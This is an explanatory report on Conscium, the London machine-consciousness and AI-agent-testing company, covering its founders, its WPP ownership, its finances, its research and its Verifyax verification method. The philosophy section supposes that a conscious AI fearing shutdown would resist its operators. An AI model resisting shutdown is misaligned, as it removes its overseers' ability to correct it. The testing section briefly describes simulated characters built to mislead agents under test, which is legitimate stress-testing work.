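# Conscium: its founding by Daniel Hulme, its founders, aims and early history

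## The five founders and the launch in 2024

Conscium is a London company that studies whether machines could be conscious, sells software for testing AI agents, and works on brain-inspired computing. Daniel Hulme, its chief executive and the chief AI officer of the advertising group WPP, registered it in January 2024 with four co-founders: Calum Chace, Ted Lappas, Panagiotis Repoussis and Ed Charvet. The menu on Conscium's *Can We Make AIs Sentient*, an event page from October 2026, lists a testing product named Verifyax and marks a second product, Neuroax, as "Coming Soon".

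Machine consciousness means subjective experience in an artificial system, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. Chace gives this definition on his website, after a rougher one, "the experience of experiencing". The wording goes back to Thomas Nagel's 1974 paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", which Chace mistakenly credits to the philosopher Ned Block. Consciousness in this sense is separate from intelligence. A program might draft contracts or win at chess without experiencing anything, so skilled performance alone cannot show whether a machine is conscious.

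An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as using software tools, to complete a task. For example, an agent can book a flight rather than only describe it. Conscium uses the term "agent verification" for testing whether an agent safely does what its makers designed it to do.

Neuromorphic computing is hardware and software modelled on the brain. An ordinary neural network passes numbers from one layer of artificial neurons to the next. In many neuromorphic systems, the neurons instead send brief pulses, called spikes, whose frequency carries information. The main attraction is lower energy use. AI Magazine (2026), in an interview with Hulme, contrasted the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts and can learn from a single example, with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which need enormous amounts of data. According to the magazine, one reason the idea had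 stayed in research laboratories for two decades was that graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, are very good at moving numbers but poor at handling spikes.

### Hulme's route to the company

Hulme took a master's degree and a doctorate in AI at University College London (UCL). His 2008 thesis, *The Path to Satisfaction*, dealt with satisfiability, a classic problem in computer science. The task is to find out whether any combination of true and false values for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Many practical problems similarly involve satisfying many constraints at once, and the number of possible combinations doubles with every variable added. According to Mi3, an Australian marketing news site, Hulme also modelled the brains of bumblebees as a doctoral student, so his interest in copying brains long predates Conscium.

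He founded Satalia, an AI consultancy whose name plays on "satisfiability", in the same year as the thesis. *Episode 5* of the podcast from UCLB, the company that commercialises UCL's research, introduces Satalia as the university's first AI spinout. Satalia combined machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, with optimisation, the search for the best way to use limited resources. It had two products. Satalia Workforce assigned staff to jobs, and the accountancy firm PwC adopted it. Satalia Delivery planned routes for van fleets and updated them whenever a customer placed an order. The furniture retailer DFS and the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths both used it.

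WPP (2021) announced on 23 August that it had bought Satalia, which then employed more than 80 people. Hulme stayed on as Satalia's chief executive and also became WPP's chief AI officer, with responsibilities including research, AI ethics, hiring and products. The announcement gave no price, and Research Live's trade press report, *WPP acquires AI company*, described it as "an undisclosed sum". The figure of $100 million often linked to Hulme comes from rumour and from *The Future of AI Verification*, a set of Conscium slides from 2025. Hulme founded Satalia and heads Conscium, so the figure is best read as the seller's account, though it may well be right.

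Mi3 reported in March 2023 that Hulme planned to use Satalia's methods at WPP to match its roughly 120,000 staff to work by their skills instead of their job titles. He kept his WPP post when he started Conscium. In *Daniel Hulme*, an article for the Brazilian trade paper Meio & Mensagem, Souza (2026) still described him as WPP's chief AI officer on 30 September 2026. AI Magazine's January issue also listed him as chief executive of Satalia, entrepreneur in residence at UCL's computer science department and a lecturer at the London School of Economics. Conscium's chief executive has therefore held at least two other senior jobs while running the company.

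Hulme may also have co-founded Faculty, a British AI firm that the consultancy Accenture agreed in 2026 to buy for $1 billion. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Daniel Hulme*, a speaker biography from 2026, lists him as a co-founder and director of the firm. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, and this one does not say what he did at Faculty or how much of it he owned.

### The four co-founders

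Calum Chace, Conscium's chief marketing officer, already had an audience as a writer and speaker on AI. He is also a founding partner of PRISM, a non-profit concerned with the possibility of sentient machines. According to PRISM's *Calum Chace*, he studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and then spent 30 years in journalism and business, mostly in strategy consulting. He then began writing and speaking about AI full-time. *Surviving AI* deals with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and *The Economic Singularity* with the future of jobs. He has also written two thrillers about the first superintelligence, *Pandora's Brain* and *Pandora's Oracle*. He and the futurist David Wood host the podcast London Futurists, where both Hulme and Lappas had been guests before they returned to discuss Conscium.

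Ted (Theodoros) Lappas is chief technology officer. He specialises in neural networks that handle several kinds of data together, such as text and images. In its 2025 slides, Conscium described him as the leader of WPP's data science team. The contributor notes to his essay with Chace in *Perspectives on Machine Consciousness* (2026) list him as joint leader of WPP's AI Lab and an assistant professor at the Athens University of Economics and Business.

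Panagiotis Repoussis works in the same university department, Marketing and Communication. His subject is operations research, the mathematics of running supply chains, fleets and factories well. According to *Repoussis Panagiotis*, his staff page at the Athens University of Economics and Business, he trained first as a chemical engineer, did graduate work at Imperial College London and in Athens, and finished his doctorate in November 2008. He is an associate professor and was on sabbatical from October 2025 to the end of September 2026. Conscium credits him with expertise in evolutionary computation, a way of solving problems in which a program generates many candidate solutions, keeps the best, varies them and repeats the process. That expertise is closely related to Satalia's old business. In 2025 he was also leading WPP's AI research lab.

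Ed Charvet is the only founder whose background is mainly in building and running companies. Conscium calls him a serial entrepreneur who has sold two businesses, the second to the technology group Datatec. He stayed with the buyer and became chief operating officer for Europe, the Middle East and Africa at Logicalis, a Datatec subsidiary. *Ed Charvet*, a profile on the organisation-chart site The Org, also lists the Logicalis post, along with an earlier spell as chief executive of Sortyourfuture.com, and gives his role at Conscium as chief operating officer. He also invests in young companies, including the medical technology firm PreActiv.

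Three of the five founders, Hulme, Lappas and Repoussis, also worked for WPP. They are the three with doctorates, and they supplied the founders' technical knowledge. Chace and Charvet, who came from outside WPP, supplied marketing and management. Lappas and Repoussis took on Conscium in addition to their work at WPP and the university. A start-up whose scientists all have other employers can draw on those employers' clients and colleagues from the first day. Conscium counts this as a strength and even lists WPP as a co-founder in its slides. But the arrangement also limits how much time the scientists can give the start-up.

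### Registration and launch

Conscium Ltd was incorporated on 10 January 2024 as a private limited company, according to Companies House, the official register of British companies. Its registered office was at Sea Containers House in London. All five founders became directors that day, and Companies House still listed them all in May 2024 (with Repoussis's surname spelled "Repousis"). Hulme is the public face of the company, and AI Magazine wrote that he founded it, but all five took on the legal duties of a director.

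The company listed its line of business as "Other information technology service activities". The British system has separate codes for scientific research, so the choice is consistent with a plan to sell products or services. But it is weak evidence of intent, since companies pick their own codes and many do so without much care.

The first research to carry Conscium's name was *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025), which proposed rules for work on machine consciousness. Patrick Butlin was then at the University of Oxford, and Lappas, one of Conscium's founders, listed both his university and the company as affiliations. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* received the paper in September 2024 and published it in March 2025. If Lappas listed Conscium on the submitted manuscript, he was writing on the subject as a member of the company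 within nine months of its registration, but he could have added the affiliation later, before publication.

The founders introduced the company to a general audience on Chace's podcast, London Futurists. In the episode *Introducing Conscium*, Chace and Wood interviewed Hulme and Lappas. The show notes call the company Hulme's "new venture" and quote its description of itself as "the world's first applied AI consciousness research organisation". They give its aim as understanding consciousness better and thereby building AI that is efficient, intelligent and safe.

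Neither host was independent of Conscium. The episode's notes open with a joke that they are interviewing "Calum's boss", and then disclose that Chace is the company's chief marketing officer and that Wood sits on its advisory board. The episode is good evidence of how the founders wanted to present Conscium in its early days, but it does little to support any claim to be first.

That claim also depends heavily on the word "applied". Academics had been writing about artificial consciousness for decades before 2024, and the podcast's list of further reading includes a paper by Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues on what different theories of consciousness imply. Conscium was therefore not the first to research the question. It could be the first *applied* organisation in the field, but an outsider would have trouble checking this because the slogan comes without a definition of "applied". By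 2026 the wording had changed, and the speaker biography that mentions Faculty calls Conscium the world's first *commercial* research organisation to understand machine consciousness. This version is easier to test, because it is true as long as no earlier company had the same purpose. It also makes it clearer that Conscium is a business.

Outlets treated the slogan differently. *Conscium founder*, a short interview with Hulme published by the British technology news site UKTN on 29 November 2024, reported that the company "claims to be" the world's first of its kind. The Org's profile of Charvet repeats the phrase as fact. UKTN introduced Hulme as co-founder and chief executive and asked him mostly about starting companies. He said founders often made the mistake of not having hard conversations at the outset about how to divide the equity, about options (rights to buy shares later) and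 about what each person had committed to do. This advice was relevant to Conscium, which had five founders and a large corporate backer.

Accounts of when Conscium began vary with what people count as the beginning. AI Magazine gives only the year, 2024. The host of Future Around & Find Out, a technology podcast, said Hulme had "just founded" the company, although it was already building a platform. Registering a company in Britain takes a short form and a small fee, and founders can do it long before they have staff, a product or anything to announce. People who date a start-up from its first real work, or from when they heard of it, will therefore give a later date than its registration. Dating Conscium from the UKTN interview puts its start more than ten months after it legally came into existence.

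## Ownership, funding and the role of WPP

Filings suggest that WPP holds more than half of Conscium's shares, while Hulme holds more than half of its votes. This is possible because British law lets a company separate share ownership from voting rights.

### What a British company must disclose

A private company in Britain files its main records at Companies House, where anyone can read them for free. They include a list of "persons with significant control", the people or companies that hold more than 25% of the shares or votes or have similar power, such as the right to appoint most of the directors. The list gives each holding as a band rather than an exact figure: more than 25% and up to 50%, more than 50% but less than 75%, or 75% and above.

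Other filings are more exact. A company confirms its details every year, including any changes in its shareholders. When it issues new shares, it has a month to report how many it issued and the price paid for each. It also files annual accounts, but a small company can leave its profit and loss account out of the public version, so outsiders can see how much cash it had at the end of the year but not how much it sold.

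Ordinary shares usually carry one vote each, but a company can create other classes with more votes or none. The official form for reporting new shares, Companies House's *Return of allotment of shares*, requires a separate table for each class and a description of its rights. If an investor buys 60 shares without votes and a founder keeps 40 shares with votes, the investor owns 60% of the shares but the founder has all the votes.

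### WPP's shares and Hulme's votes

In June 2024 Companies House listed only Hulme as a person with significant control of Conscium, with more than 50% but less than 75% of the votes. Later copies of the register on commercial websites also list WPP Group (UK) Ltd, a company within the advertising group. Endole's *Conscium Ltd*, a copy from February 2026, dates its significant control from 19 April 2024. Companies sometimes report such changes late, and the entry then carries the earlier date, which would explain why WPP was missing in June.

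Companexia's *CONSCIUM LTD*, a Spanish-language copy, puts WPP's stake at 50–75% of the shares. The site also lists 62.5% for WPP and 37.5% for Hulme, which are only the midpoints of the 50–75% and 25–50% bands. They cannot both be exact holdings, because they add up to 100% and Endole counts six shareholders.

Hulme's entry on the same site is harder to interpret because it lists him as holding both 25–50% and 50–75% of the shares, along with 50–75% of the votes. The two share bands contradict each other, so the site has probably merged an old entry with a newer one, and the voting band could be old too. However, WPP's entry lists only shares. If those shares carried normal votes, WPP would have a voting majority and Conscium would have to report it. Hulme therefore probably has a majority of the votes.

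Control of a company depends more on votes than on shares. With more than half of the votes, Hulme could appoint or remove directors on his own, although he would need 75% to change the company's constitution. WPP's shares alone would not make Conscium a WPP subsidiary, because the legal test depends mainly on votes and on power over the board. In February 2026 the board still had five members, whose nationalities and dates of birth fit the five founders. WPP had apparently not added a director of its own, though three of the five worked at WPP. WPP's shares may entitle it to a large part of any dividends or sale price, depending on the rights attached to them.

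WPP's current stake is uncertain. Conscium reported a change to WPP's entry dated 31 December 2025, the same day as one of its share issues, which suggests the stake changed in size. Companexia's company details were updated on 3 December 2025, before that change, so its 50–75% band may be out of date.

Automated copies of the register can also be wrong. CorpSignals' *Conscium Ltd*, from about June 2026, lists one owner, although its list of recent filings names WPP as a person with significant control. It also describes Conscium's address as "probably virtual" because 17 companies share it, but the address is Sea Containers House, WPP's London headquarters.

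### The accounts for 2024

Conscium's first accounts run from its registration to the end of 2024. The company filed them on 12 June 2025. They show a very small business, as the figures in Companexia's copy make clear:

| At 31 December 2024 | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Cash | £182,191 |
| Money owed to Conscium | £25,307 |
| **Current assets** (the two lines above) | £207,498 |
| Intangible assets | £211,210 |
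| Money Conscium owed | −£22,360 |
| **Net assets** | £396,348 |

Just over half of Conscium's assets were intangible, meaning things of value without physical form, such as software, patents or licences. The copy does not specify what they were, but young technology companies often record the cost of building their software as an intangible asset. Conscium acquired all of these assets in 2024 and had not yet written down any of their value, which would fit a product still in development. The company could not pay salaries with them, so the cash figure is a better guide to what it could spend.

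Conscium had an average of five employees, which may or may not include the founders. As a rough illustration, paying five people £60,000 each would cost £300,000 a year before tax and other expenses, so £182,191 would last about seven months. The real figure could be quite different because some of the founders also had salaries from WPP or a university.

The accounts also suggest that Conscium's owners had invested at least £396,348 by the end of 2024. This was the company's net assets, which equal the owners' investment plus any profits kept, less any losses. Conscium probably made no profit in 2024, because it did not launch its first commercial product until 2025. If it made a loss, the owners had invested more. Little of the money can have been loans, because Conscium owed only £22,360 in total, mostly to suppliers.

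Conscium's published accounts do not give its revenue, the total invested in it, or how much of that investment came from WPP. They also predate most of the company's commercial activity. By October 2026 its website had a pricing section and a free trial for Verifyax, its testing product. The company's expenses also included payments to PRISM and to the research group of the neuropsychologist Mark Solms.

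Conscium's accounts for 2025, due by 30 September 2026, would give a better picture, but no copy has been found. CorpSignals still showed the 2024 figures around June, when Conscium had several months left to file.

### New shares and outside money

Conscium issued new shares four times between July 2025 and January 2026. It filed corrected returns for all four on 1 March 2026. Companexia's summaries of those returns give the company's total nominal capital after each issue:

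| Date of issue | Nominal capital afterwards | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 July 2025 | £17 | £15 |
| 23 July 2025 | £27 | £10 |
| 31 December 2025 | £42 | £15 |
| 5 January 2026 | £52 | £10 |

These sums are nominal values, not what buyers paid. Nominal value is the face value a company gives its shares, and it can be far below the price. At the end of 2024 Conscium had 200,000 shares with a total nominal value of £2, or a thousandth of a penny each, but an investor could have paid several pounds for one.

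The summaries don't include the price or the buyers. The repeated increases of £15 and then £10 could mean someone was investing in agreed instalments. Conscium also filed a new constitution in August 2025, as companies often do when they create a new class of share or give an investor special rights. But issuing free shares to existing owners would also raise nominal capital.

The new shares also make the ownership bands uncertain. British law assigns owners to bands by the nominal value of their shares. The original £2 of capital was less than 4% of the £52 total in January 2026, so unless Hulme received some of the new shares, Companexia's listing of him in the 25–50% band is out of date.

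Endole counted six shareholders after the last of these share issues, and they could be the five founders plus WPP. If they are, no outside investor had bought shares by January 2026.

Searches up to early December 2026 found no announced funding round for Conscium, though it may have raised more money since its 2024 accounts. Other companies that work on the safety of AI agents have announced large rounds. Geordie AI, a London company whose software helps businesses secure and govern their agents, raised $30 million in May 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be ‘air traffic control’*. In June, Dina (2026) reported in *Patronus AI raises $50M to stress-test AI agents* that Patronus AI, a closer rival that tests agents in simulated worlds, had raised $50 million.

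Conscium has some support from the British government. On 2 December 2026, Computing & Business' *UK national security fund backs Conscium pilot to test AI agents* (2026) reported that the National Security Strategic Investment Fund was backing a trial of Verifyax. The fund is the government's venture fund for national security and defence, but the article describes support for a pilot project and mentions neither a sum nor a purchase of shares.

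### WPP as owner, sales channel and user

Conscium's *Pioneering Safe, Efficient AI*, a set of 2025 slides also titled *The Future of AI Verification*, lists WPP on the same page as the five founders and describes it as a "co-founder, investor and shareholder" that also provides managers, expertise and access to clients. "Co-founder" is a loose description, since WPP's entry on the control register is dated three months after the company was registered. WPP may have helped to plan Conscium before then, or held a stake too small to appear.

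WPP was also to be one of the first users of Conscium's product. The slides set a target of testing some of WPP's "knowledge-base" agents, which answer questions from a collection of documents, by the end of June 2025. When Conscium launched its testing platform that year, WPP's chief technology officer, Stephan Pretorius, called the partnership "a crucial step" towards making WPP's agents safe and reliable. Startups Magazine's *Conscium launches AI agent verification platform*, which quoted him, reported that WPP had built close to 30,000 agents. Neither the slides nor the article gives test results, so it is unclear how many of those agents Conscium has tested.

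The relationship with WPP is useful to Conscium because a start-up that tests agents needs a wide range of them to practise on, and most businesses would hesitate to hand theirs to a firm with no track record. WPP could supply large numbers of agents, starting with marketing, a field its staff know well. Many of its clients are large companies with their own agents, and the slides describe WPP as a channel to "the largest users of AI agents today".

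The same relationship makes it harder for Conscium to present itself as an independent tester. WPP offers its agents to clients through WPP Open, its marketing platform, and benefits if they pass. It also owns part of Conscium, which designs the tests and marks the results, and Hulme holds a senior post at both companies. Financial auditing has strict rules about this kind of connection, and a British audit firm may not hold shares in a company it audits. Here the company under test owns part of the tester, rather than the reverse, but the concern about lenient marking is much the same.

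How serious the problem is depends on who relies on the result. If WPP uses Conscium to find faults before its agents reach clients, the shareholding does little harm, because WPP has good reason to want the faults found. But if WPP shows a client a certificate from Conscium, the client would want to know that WPP part-owns the firm that issued it. The Startups Magazine article does not mention this shareholding. It mentions that WPP bought Hulme's previous company, but describes WPP's relationship with Conscium only as a partnership. Conscium's own slides are more open about the relationship.

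WPP's large stake in Conscium also creates a commercial risk for the company. Rival advertising groups may not want to send it their agents, which have business knowledge built into them.

Neither company appears to have answered these concerns in public. Pretorius's statement is about the value of testing and does not mention the shareholding. Conscium has some reasons to mark WPP's agents honestly. Its product would be worth little if agents that passed its tests then failed in use, and WPP would lose money on its shares. The platform also lets customers read the conversations behind a score, so they can check some of the marking. But they would still depend on Conscium to choose the right tests and set a sensible pass mark.

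WPP's stake in Conscium may be less of a concern in the government pilot. Paloma McGuinness, chief executive of the national security fund, said it would explore how "independent testing and monitoring" could help departments adopt AI agents. Computing & Business does not identify the makers of the agents in the trial. If WPP has no involvement with those agents, its stake gives it no obvious interest in whether they pass.

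## The research aim, the advisers and the principles

In its 2025 slides, Conscium called understanding consciousness its "north star" and planned to make its profits from agent verification and neuromorphic computing. It argued for studying whether machines could be conscious because people who ignore the question might cause suffering in machines "on a massive scale" and might also neglect "an important route to safer superintelligence".

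### Mind crime

Conscium calls the mistreatment of conscious machines "mind crime". Chace, who credits the phrase to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, writes that people might commit it by failing to notice that machines had become conscious, or by refusing to accept it. He is agnostic about whether machines will ever become conscious, but he rejects two common arguments that they can't, which are that they have no souls and that evolution did not shape their brains.

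A company can run a million copies of a program, so if one of them suffers, a million might. A conscious machine might not suffer, because suffering also requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. However, Butlin and Lappas think many conscious agents would be sentient. Agents have to judge some outcomes better than others, and such judgements may be what makes an experience feel good or bad.

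This argument should interest even people who think conscious machines are unlikely, since a small chance of suffering on that scale would justify some research. But it mainly supports research into recognising conscious machines and avoiding making them by accident. Hulme's argument about superintelligence goes further by giving a reason to build conscious machines on purpose.

### Hulme's case for a conscious superintelligence

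According to AI Magazine's *The AI Interview* (2026), Hulme used to think superintelligence was 40 years away but now works on the assumption that it will arrive within the decade. He therefore asks whether people can, and should, make it conscious rather than build what he calls a "zombie superintelligence". In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but experiences nothing.

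He reasons that people are conscious and try to reduce suffering in other things that can suffer. "Perhaps a conscious superintelligence would lean the same way," he told AI Magazine. On the podcast Future Around & Find Out, he described the empathetic AI he hopes to build as an "antivirus" against zombie AI, and admitted this sounded like "something from Marvel". He does not think today's agents are conscious.

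The argument is weakest where it moves from feeling pain to caring about the pain of others. A cat can feel pain and still torment a mouse. Most people believe that chickens can suffer, yet humans keep billions of them in poor conditions. This is uncomfortably close to Hulme's case, in which a much more intelligent being has power over a weaker one. Much of human compassion probably comes from our evolution as social animals who needed each other's help, but a superintelligence might not need any help.

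Engineers would therefore have to build concern for others into the machine, and if they knew how, they might be able to do the same for an unconscious one. An article in Scientific American similarly argues that an AI's danger depends on whether its goals conflict with humanity's long-term well-being, not on whether it feels anything. Hulme could reply that feelings help shape goals, as they do in people. That would apply to fear and resentment as well as compassion, and a machine that dreaded being switched off would have an extra motive to resist its operators.

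Building such a machine would also risk the suffering that Conscium wants to prevent. Hulme has said that he doesn't want machines to feel pain. He compares consciousness to a spinning colour wheel. Language, planning, feeling and self-awareness are separate segments, and consciousness is the white that appears only while the wheel turns. He is now trying to work out which segments produce pain. Leaving those out would spare the machine pain, but it would also remove the experience that was supposed to make the machine merciful. If a machine could instead understand suffering well enough to care about it without having suffered, it is unclear why it would need to be conscious.

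No experiment can yet settle the matter, because it would require a machine known to be conscious and a similar one known not to be, and scientists have no agreed way to tell the two apart.

### The advisory board

Conscium's 2025 slides list 14 advisers:

| Field | Advisers |
|---|---|
| Neuroscience and neuropsychology | Karl Friston, Mark Solms, Anil Seth, Moran Cerf |
| Philosophy and neuroscience | Nicholas Humphrey, Suzanne Livingston |
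| Cognitive science | Nicola Clayton, Megan Peters |
| Computer science and mathematics | Benjamin Rosman, Nikola Kasabov, Jonathan Shock |
| Neuromorphic computing | Steve Furber, Jason Eshraghian |
| Government science advice | Anthony Finkelstein |

Friston developed the free energy principle, an influential mathematical theory of how living things keep themselves in the states they need to survive. Furber helped design the first ARM processor, the ancestor of the chips in most mobile phones.

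Some of the advisers are involved in Conscium's research. Conscium called the work of Solms's laboratory the "kernel" of its own consciousness team, and Shock and Rosman co-authored that research. The company also reported joint neuromorphic projects with Furber, Kasabov and Eshraghian. It named no specific tasks for Seth, Peters, Cerf, Clayton, Livingston or Finkelstein, so the list shows only that they agreed to advise.

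### Agents with needs of their own

Solms, who works at the University of Cape Town, believes that the most basic form of consciousness is feeling, not sight or thought. His theory starts with homeostasis, the process by which living things keep temperature, oxygen and other quantities within safe limits. Reflexes handle most of this without our noticing. But in a burning building, ordinary breathing stops working, and a person has to try actions for which the body has no automatic response. The feeling of suffocation eases when an action helps and gets worse when it does not, so the person can judge each action while trying it. In mathematical terms, Solms proposes that we feel a fall in expected uncertainty as pleasure and a rise as displeasure.

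The theory also offers a reason why feelings differ in kind. Suppose an animal scores 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation. If its brain added these to get 16 out of 20 and tried only to lower the total, the animal might escape the heat and still suffocate. The brain has to track each need separately and decide which matters most at the moment. A lecturer with a full bladder, for example, may not feel it until the lecture ends.

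*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer program built on these ideas, with funding from Conscium and the Oppenheimer Memorial Trust. The agent lives in a very simple simulated world, where it finds resources to meet three competing needs. It cannot look up the true state of its body or surroundings. At each step, it estimates its condition from a limited set of signals sent by the simulator, then sends back an action. The boundary between the agent's estimates and everything outside them is called a Markov blanket.

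The agent works out which need is most pressing, picks a plan to meet it, and adjusts its confidence in the plan as results come in. Solms and colleagues propose that these changes in confidence are the physical basis of feeling. They contrast their agent with a large language model, whose mistakes do not affect its survival.

To test whether the agent feels anything, they considered an experiment from animal research called "hedonic place preference". Researchers give an animal a drug such as cocaine in one place and see whether it keeps going back. Zebrafish do, and since cocaine doesn't nourish them, a natural explanation is that they like how it feels. At a conference in Kathmandu in 2024, experts on animal and artificial consciousness chose this in an informal poll as the most convincing single test for consciousness in a non-human.

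The equivalent for the agent would be a place whose signals used to predict a resource but no longer do. Solms and colleagues predict that the agent would keep returning until its unmet need grew strong enough to override the misleading signals. They report no results from such a test.

They also accept that passing the test would prove little, since a program with a faulty sensor could go back to the same place without feeling anything. They base their argument instead on how the agent works. It has several distinct needs and must infer its own condition under uncertainty, so they think it has a point of view and may plausibly be said to feel.

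That will persuade few people who doubt that computation can produce feelings. Engineers have long built robots that estimate their own condition from unreliable sensors and balance several goals, and hardly anyone thinks those robots suffer. Solms and colleagues could answer that ordinary robots have nothing at stake. But the "survival" of their own agent is a set of numbers in a simulation, and the dispute is about whether such numbers can matter to a program. The team has built an agent that manages simulated needs and has set out a clear hypothesis about feeling, but it has not shown that the agent feels anything.

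### Advisers who disagree

Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, sits on the same advisory board as Solms and holds nearly the opposite view. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), Seth argued that consciousness is more likely to depend on life than on computation. He also called it a bad idea to create conscious AI, or even AI that only seems conscious. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he considers real artificial consciousness unlikely on AI's current path but more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. Conscium is pursuing both directions through its neuromorphic work and Solms's agents. If Seth is right, those projects carry more risk of creating a conscious machine than work on ordinary chatbots does.

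Solms and colleagues reply that Seth has already conceded much of their case. They quote him as accepting that "physically embodied robots" could have real needs for energy and repair, and that such robots might be conscious. But their agent has only a simulated body, so Seth could stand by that concession and still deny that the agent feels anything.

Seth took a firmer position in a 2026 *Nature* article with Ned Block and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. They concluded that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes, and that researchers should assume it is not. The neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026) objected in a blog post, *Unconscious by default?*, that they define intelligence so broadly that it includes anything an AI can measurably do. On that definition, no experiment could provide evidence that a machine was conscious. Fleming would rather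 test machines for abilities that scientists associate with consciousness in humans, such as monitoring one's own thoughts. His objection is a good one, but it leaves open whether consciousness requires biology, which he regards as a question for experiment.

Humphrey, a psychologist, agrees with Solms that feeling matters more than thinking, but Solms traces feeling to the brainstem, an ancient part of the brain, while Humphrey traces it to the cortex. Humphrey thinks that subjective experience evolved late and only in social animals that needed a developed sense of self. On his view, a simple agent that balances three needs would probably not have it. Conscium scheduled a 45-minute online debate between the two men for 3 November 2026, on whether people can make AIs sentient and whether they should. It was to mark the publication of *Perspectives on Machine Consciousness*, which includes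 the essay by Chace and Lappas.

Conscium deserves credit for recruiting people who disagree with one another and giving two of them a public stage. But the slides list the advisers only by name and title. An investor could easily assume that Seth endorses the search for conscious AI, when he has publicly argued against creating it.

### The five principles

Conscium paid for Butlin's work on *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, and his co-author Lappas is one of its founders, so the company helped to write the rules for its own field. In a conclusion that suits Conscium, Butlin and Lappas rejected the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's call for a worldwide moratorium on research that might create conscious machines. They argued that developers might create such machines by accident, and that research could help to prevent this. Their example was the Perceiver, an AI design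 whose developers had unintentionally given it some features of a "global workspace", a system for sharing information across the brain that one leading theory identifies with consciousness.

Conscium must do a good deal to follow the principles. Under the principle on objectives, organisations should prioritise understanding and detecting machine consciousness, both to learn about its risks and benefits and to prevent suffering. Conscium's stated concern about mind crime fits this priority well.

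The principle on development allows organisations to build conscious systems only if doing so would contribute significantly to those objectives and they take effective measures to minimise suffering, such as running few copies for short periods and keeping them away from the public. Solms and colleagues began cautiously, with an agent in a small simulation, but they write that its failures register as "distressing feelings" and mention no measures in their paper to limit that distress. Hulme's conscious superintelligence would be much harder to justify. Butlin and Lappas think the large-scale use of probably conscious systems is very unlikely to be acceptable, and they advise scepticism towards anyone who promises enormous benefits from it.

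They also call for a phased approach, in which organisations study each system before building a more advanced one and consult outside experts on whether to continue. Solms and colleagues have partly done this by asking other scientists to agree in advance on how to test their agent. Conscium's advisory board could also review the work, though Solms, Shock and Rosman would have to step aside because the work is their own.

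Butlin and Lappas want researchers to publish what they learn but withhold details that would help irresponsible people build conscious machines. Solms and colleagues published an outline of their agent without the full engineering details. They explained that their argument did not depend on those details, so safety may not have been the reason for leaving them out.

Conscium's record is weakest on communication. Butlin and Lappas warn against overconfident claims and against making conscious AI sound like a prize. They approve of the phrase "Safe AI through understanding consciousness" but criticise the slogan "Our mission is to solve consciousness". Yet in 2025 Conscium advertised a white paper called "Solving Machine Consciousness" in the same slides where it promised to "avoid overconfidence". It also made consciousness the top level of its scheme for testing agents, although there is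 no accepted test for consciousness. A chapter of Hulme's interview with Future Around & Find Out is titled "I think I've got my head around consciousness".

Other statements from the company are more careful. The slides treat the creation of conscious AI as an open question, and Chace calls himself agnostic. The overconfidence is mostly in titles and slogans, but investors and journalists are most likely to remember those.

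### The open letter, PRISM and enforcement

Conscium turned the principles into an open letter for others to sign. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that more than 100 people had signed it, including the actor and writer Stephen Fry and AI professionals at Amazon and WPP. Finkelstein, one of Conscium's advisers, had also signed. The newspaper focused on the possibility that AI systems might suffer, so the letter brought that issue to a wide audience. But some signatories had ties to Conscium or its largest shareholder, and signing it did not commit anyone to a particular action.

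Butlin and Lappas designed the principles as voluntary commitments, which nobody can enforce, and they admit that such commitments may fail when a company has strong incentives to break them. They suggest several safeguards, including a non-executive director, a board member with no management role who would check that the company keeps its promises. Conscium does not seem to have one, since only the founders appeared to sit on its board in February 2026.

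They also suggest that companies support outside organisations that promote responsible research. PRISM, the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines, is one such organisation. The non-profit began work in 2025 with Will Millership as chief executive, and its first funding came from Conscium. Chace was among its founding partners.

These ties would make PRISM a poor judge of Conscium. Butlin and Lappas write that outside bodies should be as independent as possible from the organisations they audit or criticise, and give the example of an auditor that serves several competing companies. PRISM could become more independent by finding other funders and choosing leaders with no role at Conscium. Until then, it is better placed to inform the public about machine consciousness than to oversee Conscium, its first funder.

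Investors and other backers have more power because, as Butlin and Lappas note, they could require organisations to follow the principles. WPP could require this of Conscium, and Conscium could require it of Solms's laboratory, which it supports, but neither has announced such a condition. Butlin and Lappas expect that, in the longer run, governments will probably have to pass laws that either ban conscious AI systems or protect them from mistreatment.

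## Agent verification and the attempt to join research with business

In its 2025 slides, Conscium said it would study artificial consciousness and, "in doing so", "create a profitable business". This implies that the research would help to create the products, rather than only being funded by their profits. The company divided the work among three teams, for consciousness, verification and neuromorphics, and the verification team's product reached the market first.

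### How the test works

The test's structure comes from video games. The agent under test is the main character, and computer programs play everyone it meets. Each character has a personality, goals, a memory, and a list of the data, tools and other characters it can reach. A character might be a helpful colleague or might try to mislead the agent.

A program called the game maker prepares the simulation. It creates the characters, chooses the documents and tools, sets the difficulty and writes the correct answers, then switches off. A human expert can do this job instead. During the simulation, a second program, the storyteller, can introduce surprises, such as removing a tool or changing a character's goals. When time runs out, an evaluator program reviews the characters' memories, compares what happened with the correct answers and writes a report. It can also interview the agent.

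Conscium treats the agent as a "black box", meaning testers see its inputs and outputs but not how it works inside. Customers can therefore have an agent tested without handing over its code.

The slides set out five levels of testing. The examples in this table are invented, and imagine an agent that handles business travel:

| Level | What Conscium tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knowledge, with basic checks such as consistency | Explains the limit on hotel prices |
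| 2 | Use of tools, including several together | Finds a booking and files the expense claim |
| 3 | Reasoning and planning in realistic situations | Rearranges a trip after an airline cancels a flight |
| 4 | Internal states, such as morality | Refuses to help an employee cheat |
| 5 | Consciousness | Has experiences of its own |

### A worked example at level 1

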